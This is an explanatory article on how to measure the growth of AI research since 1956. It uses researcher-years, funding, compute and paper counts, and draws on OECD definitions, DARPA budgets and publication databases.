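# Measuring the size of the AI field: researchers, funding and compute since 1956

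## The three quantities and how they are defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as understanding speech, proving theorems or writing software. Histories of the field usually begin with a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Seventy years later, the field employs hundreds of thousands of people, and its companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nobody has kept a continuous record of the research effort in between, so its size is harder to determine.

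The field's age, seventy years, is a simple but poor measure of how much AI research has been done, because the amount of work done in a year was very different in 1956 and 2026. If effort had grown by a steady 8% a year, it would be nearly 220 times greater in 2026 than in 1956, and the nine years from 2018 to 2026 would account for half of all the AI research ever done. With faster growth, the early decades would account for an even smaller share.

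The choice of unit can change a forecast. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated each calendar year since 1956 as one trial that might have produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Counting trials in researcher-years or computing power could raise that estimate by a factor of two to four, because both inputs are growing and many more trials would fall in the coming years than if each year counted as one.

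### Researcher-years, funding and compute

The history of AI can be measured by three inputs instead of by years: researchers' work, money and computing power. Sinick and a co-author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posed the question in these terms in 2014.

A researcher-year is one person doing research full time for one year, or the equivalent, such as two people each working half time for a year. Some estimates use quality-adjusted researcher-years, which are weighted by how much each person contributes compared with a chosen standard researcher. Funding is the money that governments, companies and others spend on AI research and development in a given period.

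Compute is the computing work that goes into AI. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Research compute includes experiments as well as training but excludes the computing that serves users, though authors define its limits differently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds training and experimental compute together and omits inference, the running of a finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts inference when a laboratory runs AI systems to help with its own research, and treats the computing for training runs as a separate input.

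The boundary between research compute and other compute matters a good deal in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Counting all of that spending as research compute would overstate research compute by as much as half.

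The three inputs overlap because money pays for both people and chips. Of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Salaries came out of the remainder. Funding therefore already includes most of the other two inputs, and adding a laboratory's chip costs or payroll to its budget counts the same resources twice.

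### Stocks, flows and units

A stock is an amount that exists at one date, such as the chips installed in data centers on December 31. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold, dollars spent or researcher-years worked in a year. Yearly flows add up to a cumulative total, but adding up yearly stocks of chips would count a chip installed in 2023 and still running in 2025 three times. Cumulative totals are relevant to how much effort it took to bring AI to its present state, and yearly totals to how large the field is now.

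Purchases of chips and buildings are capital expenditure, meaning money spent on assets that last for years. The spending appears in the accounts when a company buys the asset, but the computing takes place over the years that the asset is in use, so funding and compute can peak in different years even for the same machines.

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the work a machine has done, and FLOP per second measures its speed. Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their rated speed perform about 10^24 FLOP.

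Unlike counts of operations, dollar figures need to be corrected for inflation. A nominal sum is the figure in the original budget, and a real sum is that figure after the correction. US consumer prices are about twelve times their 1956 level, so a grant of $1 million from 1956 corresponds to roughly $12 million today. This correction is reasonable for a budget that consists mostly of salaries. It fails for chips, because a dollar buys far more computing now than it did even five years ago, and a general price index does not capture that gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no ready-made price index fits AI research, since compute prices fall fast while wages do not.

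### The OECD's definitions of R&D and of a researcher

Governments have had a common standard for counting research for most of AI's history. Experts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, first agreed on it in Frascati, Italy, in 1962 and have revised it six times, according to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*.

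The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (planned and budgeted), and transferable or reproducible, so that others can use its findings.

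For a software project to count as R&D, the OECD also requires that its completion depend on a scientific or technological advance. A more efficient algorithm based on a new technique qualifies, but routine debugging and business applications built with known methods and existing tools do not. Adapting a product for one customer qualifies only if the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program. A lot of well-paid work at AI companies doesn't meet this requirement.

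The OECD defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It classifies people by the work they do, regardless of job title, degree or seniority. Doctoral students engaged in R&D and managers who plan the scientific side of a project both count as researchers. Technicians, who may write programs or run experiments under a researcher's direction, form a separate category. This distinction is hard to apply in AI laboratories, where "research scientists" and "research engineers" often do much the same work.

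Statisticians count researchers in two ways. Headcount is the number of individuals who contribute to R&D, preferably counted on a given date. Full-time equivalent (FTE) is the hours a person or group actually spent on R&D divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A professor who spends 40% of the year on research and the rest on teaching counts as one in the headcount and 0.4 in FTE. Nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, however long their hours. The OECD recommends leaving out people who give less than a tenth of their working time to R&D, about 20 days a year. The FTE total for a year is the number of researcher-years worked.

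The OECD asks for both because counting only people whose main job is research understates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it. Headcounts also count the same person twice when two institutions report them, which is a problem in AI because some professors hold a second post at a company.

None of this gives an official count of AI researchers. The OECD's list of research fields includes computer and information sciences but has no separate entry for AI.

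### Growth rates and doubling times

If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting size. Setting that expression equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 8% a year, g is 0.08 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.077, or about 9 years. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is an increase of 150%, so g is 1.5 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about 9 months. Reading "a factor of 2.5" as "an increase of 250%" is an easy mistake, and it shortens the calculated doubling time to under seven months.

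The growth rate also determines how much of the cumulative total is recent. After a long run of steady growth at an annual rate g, the cumulative total is (1 + g)/g times the latest year's amount. At 8% growth, that is 13.5 times. If the amount grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it is only 1.7 times, so the latest year accounts for 60% of the total.

Inputs that have no common unit can be combined using their growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as the average growth in human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute for research, each weighted by its share of R&D spending. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on researchers and two-thirds on compute, and in one year doubles its researchers and triples its compute, its research effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/3) × 3^(2/3), or about 2.6.

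The weights are based on the assumption that a laboratory minimises its costs by buying each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of effort. Its budget shares then show how strongly effort responds to each input. If the laboratory has misjudged what helps its research, the shares reflect only its beliefs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference for research, and the staff numbers available for AI companies do not separate researchers from other employees.

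### Who counts as working on AI

Each of these measures needs a rule for which work counts as AI. In April 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposed one for what it calls AI development jobs, a wider group than researchers. The rule considers whether a role contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical AI skills. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) applied it to US job advertisements in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. They counted a job only if it clearly contributed directly, or if it might contribute directly and clearly required technical AI skills. The rule includes a project manager on an AI development team but excludes a cloud database administrator.

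Four invented people, set against the OECD's definition and CSET's rule, show how much is left to judgement.

| Person | Doing R&D, by the OECD's definition? | Doing AI, by CSET's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A statistician in 1985 who devises a new way to build decision trees | Yes | Yes in hindsight, since decision trees are now standard machine learning; in 1985 the work went by the name of statistics |
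| A speech engineer in 1995 who works on a telephone company's speech recogniser | Yes for a new recognition technique, no for fitting the existing system to another customer | Yes, though many in the trade called it signal processing |
| A recommender-system engineer in 2015 who trains models to rank videos | For part of the year: new algorithms count, routine retraining does not | Yes |
| A data-center engineer in 2026 who plans power and cooling for a cluster of AI chips | Usually no | No, though a colleague who writes the software that spreads a training run across the cluster would count |

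The statistician is counted only if the field is defined by its present-day content rather than by the labels of the time, and that definition also includes a large part of 1980s statistics. The recommender engineer is hard to count because he might be a full AI development worker but only 0.3 of a researcher. The data-center engineer is not included in the count of people, but her salary may well be part of what the laboratory pays for compute.

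The number of AI workers depends heavily on the definition used. Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated that 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. Under CSET's earlier definition, which included whole occupations, the figure was nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many. The larger figure is closer to a count of people who could work on AI than of people who do. Even among advertisements for data scientists since 2010, only 52% were for AI development.

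If the broad count were always fifty times the narrow one, both would grow at the same rate. Their growth rates differ when the ratio changes. Suppose 100 people are clearly AI researchers and another 900 arguably are. If the first group doubles while the second stays the same size, the narrow count grows by 100% and the broad count by 10%.

The number of AI patents, a measure of research output rather than input, depends heavily on how those patents are identified. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) used four methods to find AI inventions among US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 67,187. A World Intellectual Property Organization method that combines keywords with patent classes found 158,652. A search for patents that cite AI research papers found 178,004, and a machine-learning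 classifier from the US patent office found 595,047. Only 1.36% of the patents found by at least one method were found by all four.

The four sets also showed different trends. In the most recent years, growth sped up in the keyword and World Intellectual Property Organization sets and slowed in the other two. Hötte and colleagues suggest that the keywords did so well because they lean towards deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that came to dominate the field in the 2010s. Counts of people can drift for a similar reason. When statisticians and signal-processing engineers begin to describe their work as AI, a count based on job titles or keywords rises, even though nobody has changed jobs.

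## What historical records show for 1956 to the 1990s

Estimates of the field's early size rely on records kept for other purposes, mainly grant files, agency budgets, membership rolls of professional societies and conference registrations. Most of the figures are American, and many concern one funder, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972).

### Dartmouth, MIT and the first ARPA money

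In September 1955 John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer study of machine intelligence. The foundation granted $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. That is about $90,000 in 2026 dollars. The grant mostly paid the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid the researchers they sent. About ten people took part. If all ten had stayed for two months, the workshop would have totaled 1.7 researcher-years, with the grant covering only the academics' share.

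Some early groups had no AI grant. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in September 1957 after a conversation with the director of the university's military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and in return they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's six mathematics graduate students. The group had at most ten people besides the secretary. The laboratory's budget covered the group's costs, so a search for AI grants would miss them.

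Other early work also drew on general budgets. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, a think tank, paid for almost all of the work on Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote. IBM supported AI in the 1950s until an internal report of about 1960 argued against broad support, though some work on checkers and chess continued.

ARPA made the field much bigger. It set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) in 1962. According to the National Research Council, the office had $15 million a year by 1965, which is nearly $160 million in 2026 dollars. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

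It is hard to determine how much of the $15 million went to AI. IPTO also paid for computer graphics, networking and time-sharing (a way for many people to use one large computer at once). Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, had a broad idea of AI that included graphics. The office had no formal AI program until Lawrence Roberts became director in 1969. Its grant-holders kept few accounts that would help. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's computing program of the 1980s, Newell recalled telling ARPA only in general terms what his group would do with the money.

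### Converting Project MAC's budget into researcher-years

Project MAC, which ARPA began funding at MIT in 1963, is one of the few cases where the AI share of a budget can be estimated. Its main purpose was time-sharing, but it also supported Minsky's group. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year and the AI share at roughly one-third, which is about $770,000. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) gives the same figures in almost the same words, so it probably repeats the earlier book and isn't independent evidence.

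Dividing this sum by the full cost of a researcher gives the number of researcher-years it could buy. Full cost means salary and benefits plus the university's overhead, technical and clerical help, and a share of the equipment. Suppose that it came to $30,000 a year in the mid-1960s, or about $315,000 in 2026 dollars. This is an assumption, not a figure from MIT's accounts. Then:

$2,300,000 × 1/3 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 26 researcher-years per year

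At a full cost of $20,000 the estimate would be 38, and at $45,000 it would be 17. The cost assumption alone could therefore make the estimate too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The AI share is less certain. In another chapter of the same book, the National Research Council puts Project MAC's total funding from 1963 to 1970 at $25 million, of which $1 million reached MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A third of $2.3 million a year for eight years would be more than $6 million. The $1 million may have been a single award, or other groups in the project may have done work that counted as AI. But if it was all the AI money for those eight years, it came to $125,000 a year, and the estimate falls from 26 researcher-years to 4.

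Including both sources of error, the estimate ranges from 3 to 38. The upper half is more plausible, since Minsky and McCarthy had up to ten people at MIT before ARPA's computing office existed. Even so, an estimate from a single grant with a known budget and purpose could be several times too high or too low.

A better cost figure would not fix the method's other weaknesses. The method would miss the research time of a professor whose salary came out of MIT's teaching budget instead of the grant. It would also overcount researchers in a year when the laboratory bought a computer, because it would treat the price of the machine as spending on researchers.

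### The dispute over a winter in the 1970s

The phrase "AI winter" comes from a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to an archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, it referred to a chain reaction in which researchers become pessimistic, the press follows, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. Later writers also applied the phrase to the 1970s. In the usual account, the first winter lasted from 1974 to 1980. Haigh attributes this account more to online summaries than to scholarly history.

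That account starts with two events. In 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from basic research without a direct military use. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote a highly critical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country. He thinks it is unclear whether the survey set off a wider collapse. The sociologist James Fleck wrote in 1982 that Lighthill's report and a US equivalent led DARPA to move money from robotics to mission-oriented work, but the American AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

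In the early 1970s, DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council, though the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. In 1971 it also started a large new project, Speech Understanding Research, at $3 million a year for five years (about $24 million a year in 2026 dollars). A second five-year project was meant to follow, but DARPA ended the program after the first because of a dispute over whether the systems had met their goals.

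Roland writes that George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, held IPTO's total budget flat and made drastic cuts to speech research. US consumer prices rose by about 13% between 1975 and 1977, so a flat budget lost about 11% of its purchasing power. DARPA's total funding in constant dollars fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not returned to its 1970 level by 1979.

Basic research fared worse than total funding. Its share of IPTO's money fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the budget for 1980. If the total had stayed the same, that drop alone would have cut basic research funding by 30%, even before inflation. This was a serious cut for researchers at MIT or Stanford who wanted to work on general questions of intelligence. Much of the money was still in the field, but it now paid for applications, such as a simulated Navy command center.

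Haigh's evidence concerns people and comes mostly from SIGART, the AI special interest group that members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded in 1966. The few dated counts for the field's first decades fit in a short table.

| Date | Who was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth participants | about 10 |
| 1957 | MIT project: professors, programmers and students | at most 10 |
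| 1969 | SIGART members | about 620 |
| 1973 | SIGART members | 1,241 |
| 1977 | Registrants at the International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI) | nearly 1,000 |
| Mid-1978 | SIGART members | 3,500 |

SIGART membership grew by about 19% a year from 1969 to 1973 and by about 23% a year from 1973 to 1978, the years that the usual account treats as the worst of the winter. The growth of computing alone doesn't explain this, because total ACM membership grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, while SIGART's more than quintupled. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

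These numbers rule out a general loss of interest in AI. They are weaker evidence about research effort, because anyone in the ACM could join SIGART without doing any AI research. Membership could have tripled because students and programmers joined only to read the group's bulletin. The bulletin later described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many sites with fewer workers, and people scattered across other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them.

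The IJCAI figure is a stricter test because people had to register for the conference and usually travel to it, but a figure for one year can't show a trend. Haigh also reports that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, though books attacking AI would have contributed to the increase. He presents his two data sources as a first step.

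The funding and membership figures are compatible. The cuts fell on the few laboratories that had received most of the early defense money. As Haigh points out, their staff and graduates were also the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so their experience became the field's collective memory. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to universities that had never had a large ARPA contract. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) also describes a decade of tighter defense money and wide public doubt that was nonetheless "immensely fruitful" for research.

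It is less clear who paid for the new people. Roland writes that the federal government's share of US spending on computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to a quarter when Heilmeier took over DARPA and 15% in 1979. AI probably depended more on public money than the rest of computing did, because it had produced few technologies that a company could sell. But some of the growth must have come from university teaching posts and company laboratories, which DARPA's accounts do not cover. An estimate of the field's size based on DARPA's budget would therefore show little or no growth in the mid-1970s, when the number of people involved was probably rising quickly.

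The United States probably had a funding squeeze in the 1970s, worst for basic research at the leading laboratories, but not a winter in the sense of the 1984 debate. Britain's main center did shrink. Researcher-years in the field as a whole very likely grew, though more slowly than SIGART's membership, which rose 23% a year, if many of the new members were only onlookers.

### Government programs of the 1980s

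Defense funding recovered before the AI boom of the 1980s. Robert Kahn agreed in 1979 to direct IPTO on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had reached $82 million, or about $280 million in 2026 dollars. That was 1.8 times the 1965 level in real terms, though it still covered much besides AI.

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a planned ten-year, $1 billion effort. If spread evenly over 1984 to 1993, that would be about $2.7 billion in 2026 dollars. The program combined AI with microelectronics and faster computers, with three military applications: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy.

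The National Research Council reprints estimates of total federal AI funding with and without the Strategic Computing program. The difference between the two is the program's actual spending on AI in its first five years.

| Year | Other federal AI research ($ million) | Strategic Computing's AI research ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Total in 2026 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 57 | 49 | 106 | 335 |
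| 1985 | 94 | 63 | 157 | 480 |
| 1986 | 136 | 116 | 252 | 760 |
| 1987 | 165 | 92 | 257 | 745 |
| 1988 | 159 | 115 | 274 | 765 |

Over the five years, Strategic Computing put $435 million into AI, or roughly $1.3 billion in 2026 dollars. Total federal funding grew 2.6-fold in nominal terms and 2.3-fold in real terms. Nearly all the real growth came between 1984 and 1986.

The 1988 total would pay for about 2,400 researcher-years at the inflation-adjusted cost per researcher assumed for Project MAC, or between 1,600 and 3,600 with the same margin for cost. The true number was probably lower, since the program also bought machines. About 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defense firms. These estimates count all of the program's AI spending as applied research, although the National Research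 Council warns that such budget categories are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, did much to persuade other governments to spend. It aimed to build a new kind of computer for logical reasoning. It is usually estimated to have cost the Japanese government a little over ¥50 billion by 1992. Because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project, that total is about $200 million at the 1982 exchange rate and about $400 million at the 1992 rate, or between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion in 2026 dollars. At the 1982 rate, the whole project cost less than the US government spent on AI in 1986.

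Britain responded with the Alvey program, which started in 1983 with a plan to spend about £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The plan was worth about $530 million at the exchange rate of the time, or $1.8 billion in 2026 dollars. The program covered AI, under the name of "intelligent knowledge-based systems", but also other subjects such as chip design and software engineering, so the full £350 million would greatly overstate what Britain spent on AI. The billion dollars of Strategic Computing would also overstate AI spending, as would, to a lesser extent, the budget of the Fifth Generation, which spent heavily on hardware.

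### Companies and laboratories after 1986

Many companies entered the field in the 1980s, mainly to build expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Some bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language that most AI researchers used. No total exists for what these companies spent on research. The best available figure is for sales, from the 1990s. A 1997 review put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million a year, about 70% of the commercial AI market, which implies a total of around $360 million.

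Sales are a poor measure of how much research companies did. If vendors had spent a fifth of their revenue on research, the total would have been about $70 million a year, much less than the federal government's $274 million in 1988. This estimate excludes companies that built expert systems for their own use, such as Digital Equipment Corporation, which used one to configure its computers. These projects may have employed more people than the vendors, though much of the work would not count as research under the OECD's definition.

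The commercial AI market collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Cheaper general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that investors stopped backing AI start-ups as their sales slumped, and that groups inside large companies could no longer win resources by calling their work AI. Some of these groups continued under other names, and in the 1990s companies sold the same rule-based automation as "business logic".

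The $360 million market of the late 1990s also shows that commercial AI didn't disappear. The National Research Council found that US patents related to AI, most of them held by private firms, rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Some of that growth came from a change in the rules on patenting algorithms. How far the commercial market fell is unknown, because no figure for its peak uses the same definition as the 1997 review.

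*AI winter* lists Strategic Computing's cancellation of new AI spending in 1988 as a setback, but the program's AI funding that year was higher than in 1987 and almost equal to its 1986 peak. Cancelling new projects does not stop payments on existing contracts, so any effect on the totals would have come later. DARPA did cut its funding for basic AI research from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but civilian agencies raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, and total federal support for basic AI research stayed at about $86 million.

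DARPA's information sciences budget, which covered its basic AI research along with other computing work, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a cut of about 45% after inflation. Even if all $22 million had gone to AI, it would have been worth less than half of what DARPA spent on basic AI research in 1988. Applied work had more money, including about $60 million in 1995 for a program in intelligent systems and software. But AI was by then spread over several such programs, so there is no mid-1990s total to compare with the $187 million that DARPA spent on basic and applied AI in 1988.

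Staff numbers probably fell less than DARPA's funding for basic research. Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas of computer science. Grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. A tenured professor who loses a grant may do less research and train fewer successors, so researcher-years can fall while headcount stays steady.

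Conference attendance fell more steeply than any other count of people in the field. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, then fell sharply to a low around 1999, according to Haigh, who gives no absolute numbers. The peak came at the height of the commercial boom, when many attendees presumably worked for companies that sold AI products or were thinking of buying them. Their departure would have reduced attendance without removing many researchers from the field. Attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By then the two general conferences, AAAI's and IJCAI, had lost their dominance, and the field was spread over about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision.

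Changes in what counted as AI make the decline look worse than it was. IBM's speech recognition group began training statistical models on large collections of text in the 1970s but did not think of its work as AI. DARPA, however, had classed its own 1970s speech program as AI. Psychologists, physicists and electrical engineers did much of the research on neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. A count limited to AI departments and conferences would leave out many of the people whose methods later took over the field, and would leave out more of them in 1995 than in 1975.

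## Counting publications

Grant files and membership rolls cover the AI field incompletely, and mostly in the United States. Research papers provide a longer record, from the 1960s to the present, and cover most countries. But papers vary greatly in how much work they take, so publication counts are better evidence of how fast the field grew than of how many people worked in it.

### How a count is made

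Anyone who counts AI papers has to choose a database, decide which of its papers are about AI, and remove duplicates. Each choice can change the total. A database may cover journals well but miss conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work. AI papers may be identified by keyword, by subject heading or by a program that classifies them automatically. The same research can appear as a preprint (posted online before peer review) in 2022, a conference paper in 2023 and a journal article in 2024. If the database keeps a separate record for each version, the research is counted three times unless the duplicates are removed.

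The best-known series comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* draws on OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications, and keeps only English-language papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science. A program called the CSO Classifier then uses each paper's title and abstract to match it to a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks first for direct mentions of the topics, then for words with related meanings, and finally drops poor matches and adds broader categories. The report counts papers matched to the 2,369 topics that belong to AI.

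To tell journal articles from conference papers, Stanford HAI matches its records to DBLP, a carefully maintained bibliography of computer science. It matches them first by DOI, a permanent identifier for each publication, and then by title and year. It counts each paper in the year of its latest version, so research that first appeared in 2022 may count toward 2024. The text of the 2026 report gives journal articles as 62.8% of AI papers in 2024, but the numbers in its chart work out to about 48%.

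Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the computer science label makes the count too low, because it leaves out researchers in fields such as the social sciences who use AI methods. The classifier probably inflates the count, because a paper that applies an existing neural network to photographs of faulty bolts may match an AI topic without adding anything to AI. The topic list has also changed. The January 2025 version added more than 150 AI topics, which probably helps the classifier more with recent papers than with old ones.

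### The 2014 MIRI estimate

In 2014 Sinick and his co-author at MIRI tried to measure AI as a share of computer science. A share can be more reliable than a total. If a database misses 30% of the papers in each field, both totals are 30% too low, but the ratio between them is still right. The ratio is wrong if the database misses a larger fraction of the papers in one field than in the other.

Most of their figures came from Microsoft Academic Search, a database that had separate headings for AI and for three related fields: machine learning and pattern recognition, computer vision, and natural language and speech. So they calculated many of the shares twice, with and without the related fields.

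| Measure | Computer science | AI | AI share | Share with related fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2005–2010 | – | – | about 10% | about 20% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 3,519 | 361 | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million | 16% | 39% |
| Members of two IEEE societies | about 85,000 | about 7,000 | 8% | – |
| Turing Awards | 46 | 6 | 13% | – |
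| Nevanlinna Prizes | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | – |
| US National Science Foundation budget, 2011 | $636 million | $56 million | 9% | – |
| Organizations | 11,338 | 7,125 | 63% | 192% |

Sinick and his co-author concluded from these figures that AI research made up roughly 10% of computer science research. They took the prizes as a hint that its quality was similar.

Some of the agreement around 10% is weaker than it looks. The science foundation's budget had no line for AI, so the study took a $169 million division with three programs, assumed each received a third, and counted one as AI. The prizes are few, and counting the seven Turing Awards on the study's own list of AI winners, instead of six, would raise the share to 15%. The 10% share of papers also leaves out most of machine learning and computer vision, which later became the center of the field. The 20% share includes them but counts a paper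 twice if it appears under two headings, so the best figure for AI in today's sense is probably between 10% and 20%.

The figures for organizations do not fit at all. Sinick and his co-author called the result a puzzle and gave it little weight. One likely reason for the 63% is that a university with a single AI paper counts as much as one with a thousand, and most universities with a computer science department had at least one AI paper. The 192% cannot be a true share, and probably arose because a university active in all four fields counted four times.

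Searches on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, also overstated the size of AI relative to computer science. A search for "artificial intelligence" returned about 30% as many results as one for "computer science" when limited to recent years, and 65% as many with no date limit. These ratios were too high because a paper can mention AI without being AI research, and many computer science papers never use the term "computer science".

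The study also found that the number of AI papers published each year at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, which is growth of at least 15% a year. From 1995 to 2010 it grew by about 50% every five years, or 8.4% a year. Over the 45 years, the yearly number of papers grew at least 216-fold. AI's share of computer science hardly changed between 1990 and 2010, so AI grew about as fast as the rest of computer science in those years.

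Sinick and his co-author did not estimate growth in the number of AI researchers. As a very weak substitute, they cited growth of 3.3% a year in the number of researchers of all kinds in OECD countries between 1995 and 2005. The number of AI papers grew more than twice as fast. People may have moved into AI from other fields, or each researcher may have published more, and the paper count alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

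### Recent series and why they differ

Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers published worldwide in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, when AI made up 40.9% of computer science papers. Digital Science, a company that sells research data, has a much lower count, with just under 10,000 papers in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*).

Older editions of the AI Index used data from CSET, and their counts differ just as widely. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 496,010 papers in English and Chinese for 2021. CSET then changed its databases and method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) implies only about 240,000 for the same year, although a footnote describes the new numbers as "slightly" different.

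| Series | First year | Last year | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | 200,000 (2010) | 496,000 (2021) | 8.6% |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition | 88,000 (2010) | 242,000 (2022) | 8.8% |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 8.8% |
| Digital Science, from Ellis | just under 10,000 (2000) | 60,000 (2024) | about 8% |

The two counts for 2024 differ by a factor of 4.3. Digital Science used its own very large database, Dimensions, which was also one of the six sources that CSET merged for the 2023 edition, so missing records are unlikely to explain the gap. Digital Science probably used a much narrower rule for what counts as AI. For example, a rule that assigns each paper to one main field would put the paper on faulty bolts under manufacturing, while the AI Index could still count it as AI because of one matching topic.

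The growth rates can still match if the ratio between the counts stays about the same, as with narrow and broad counts of AI workers. The four series all grew by 8% to 9% a year, as did Sinick's for 1995 to 2010, so the yearly number of AI papers has probably doubled every eight or nine years since the mid-1990s. The series are not fully independent, since their databases overlap. Their growth also varies much more from one year to the next. Stanford HAI reported growth of 1.1% for 2022 from CSET's data and 19.7% for 2023 from OpenAlex. The last year in any series is the least reliable, because databases can take months to add new papers.

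The choice of rule also affects international comparisons. Using one definition, CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* found that China's output passed the European Union's in 2015 and the United States' in 2018. A study described in Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* found that China's output exceeded that of both combined by 2022. In Digital Science's count, China matched the combined output of the United States, the European Union and Britain only in 2024.

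AI's share of computer science papers rose from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The 2013 figure is close to Sinick's 20% for AI and its related fields, so the share seems to have been fairly stable until the early 2010s and then nearly doubled.

Dividing the number of AI papers by their share of all computer science papers gives a total of about 472,000 computer science papers in 2013 and 581,000 in 2023. The number of AI papers rose by 141,000 over that period while the total rose by only 109,000, so the number of papers on other computer science subjects fell. Much of the growth in AI papers must have come from people already in computer science who took up AI or began to use its methods in their own specialty.

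### Splicing an old series to a new one

None of these series covers the whole period, so a long record requires splicing, which joins two series by matching them in a year that both cover:

adjusted old count = old count × (new count in the shared year ÷ old count in the shared year)

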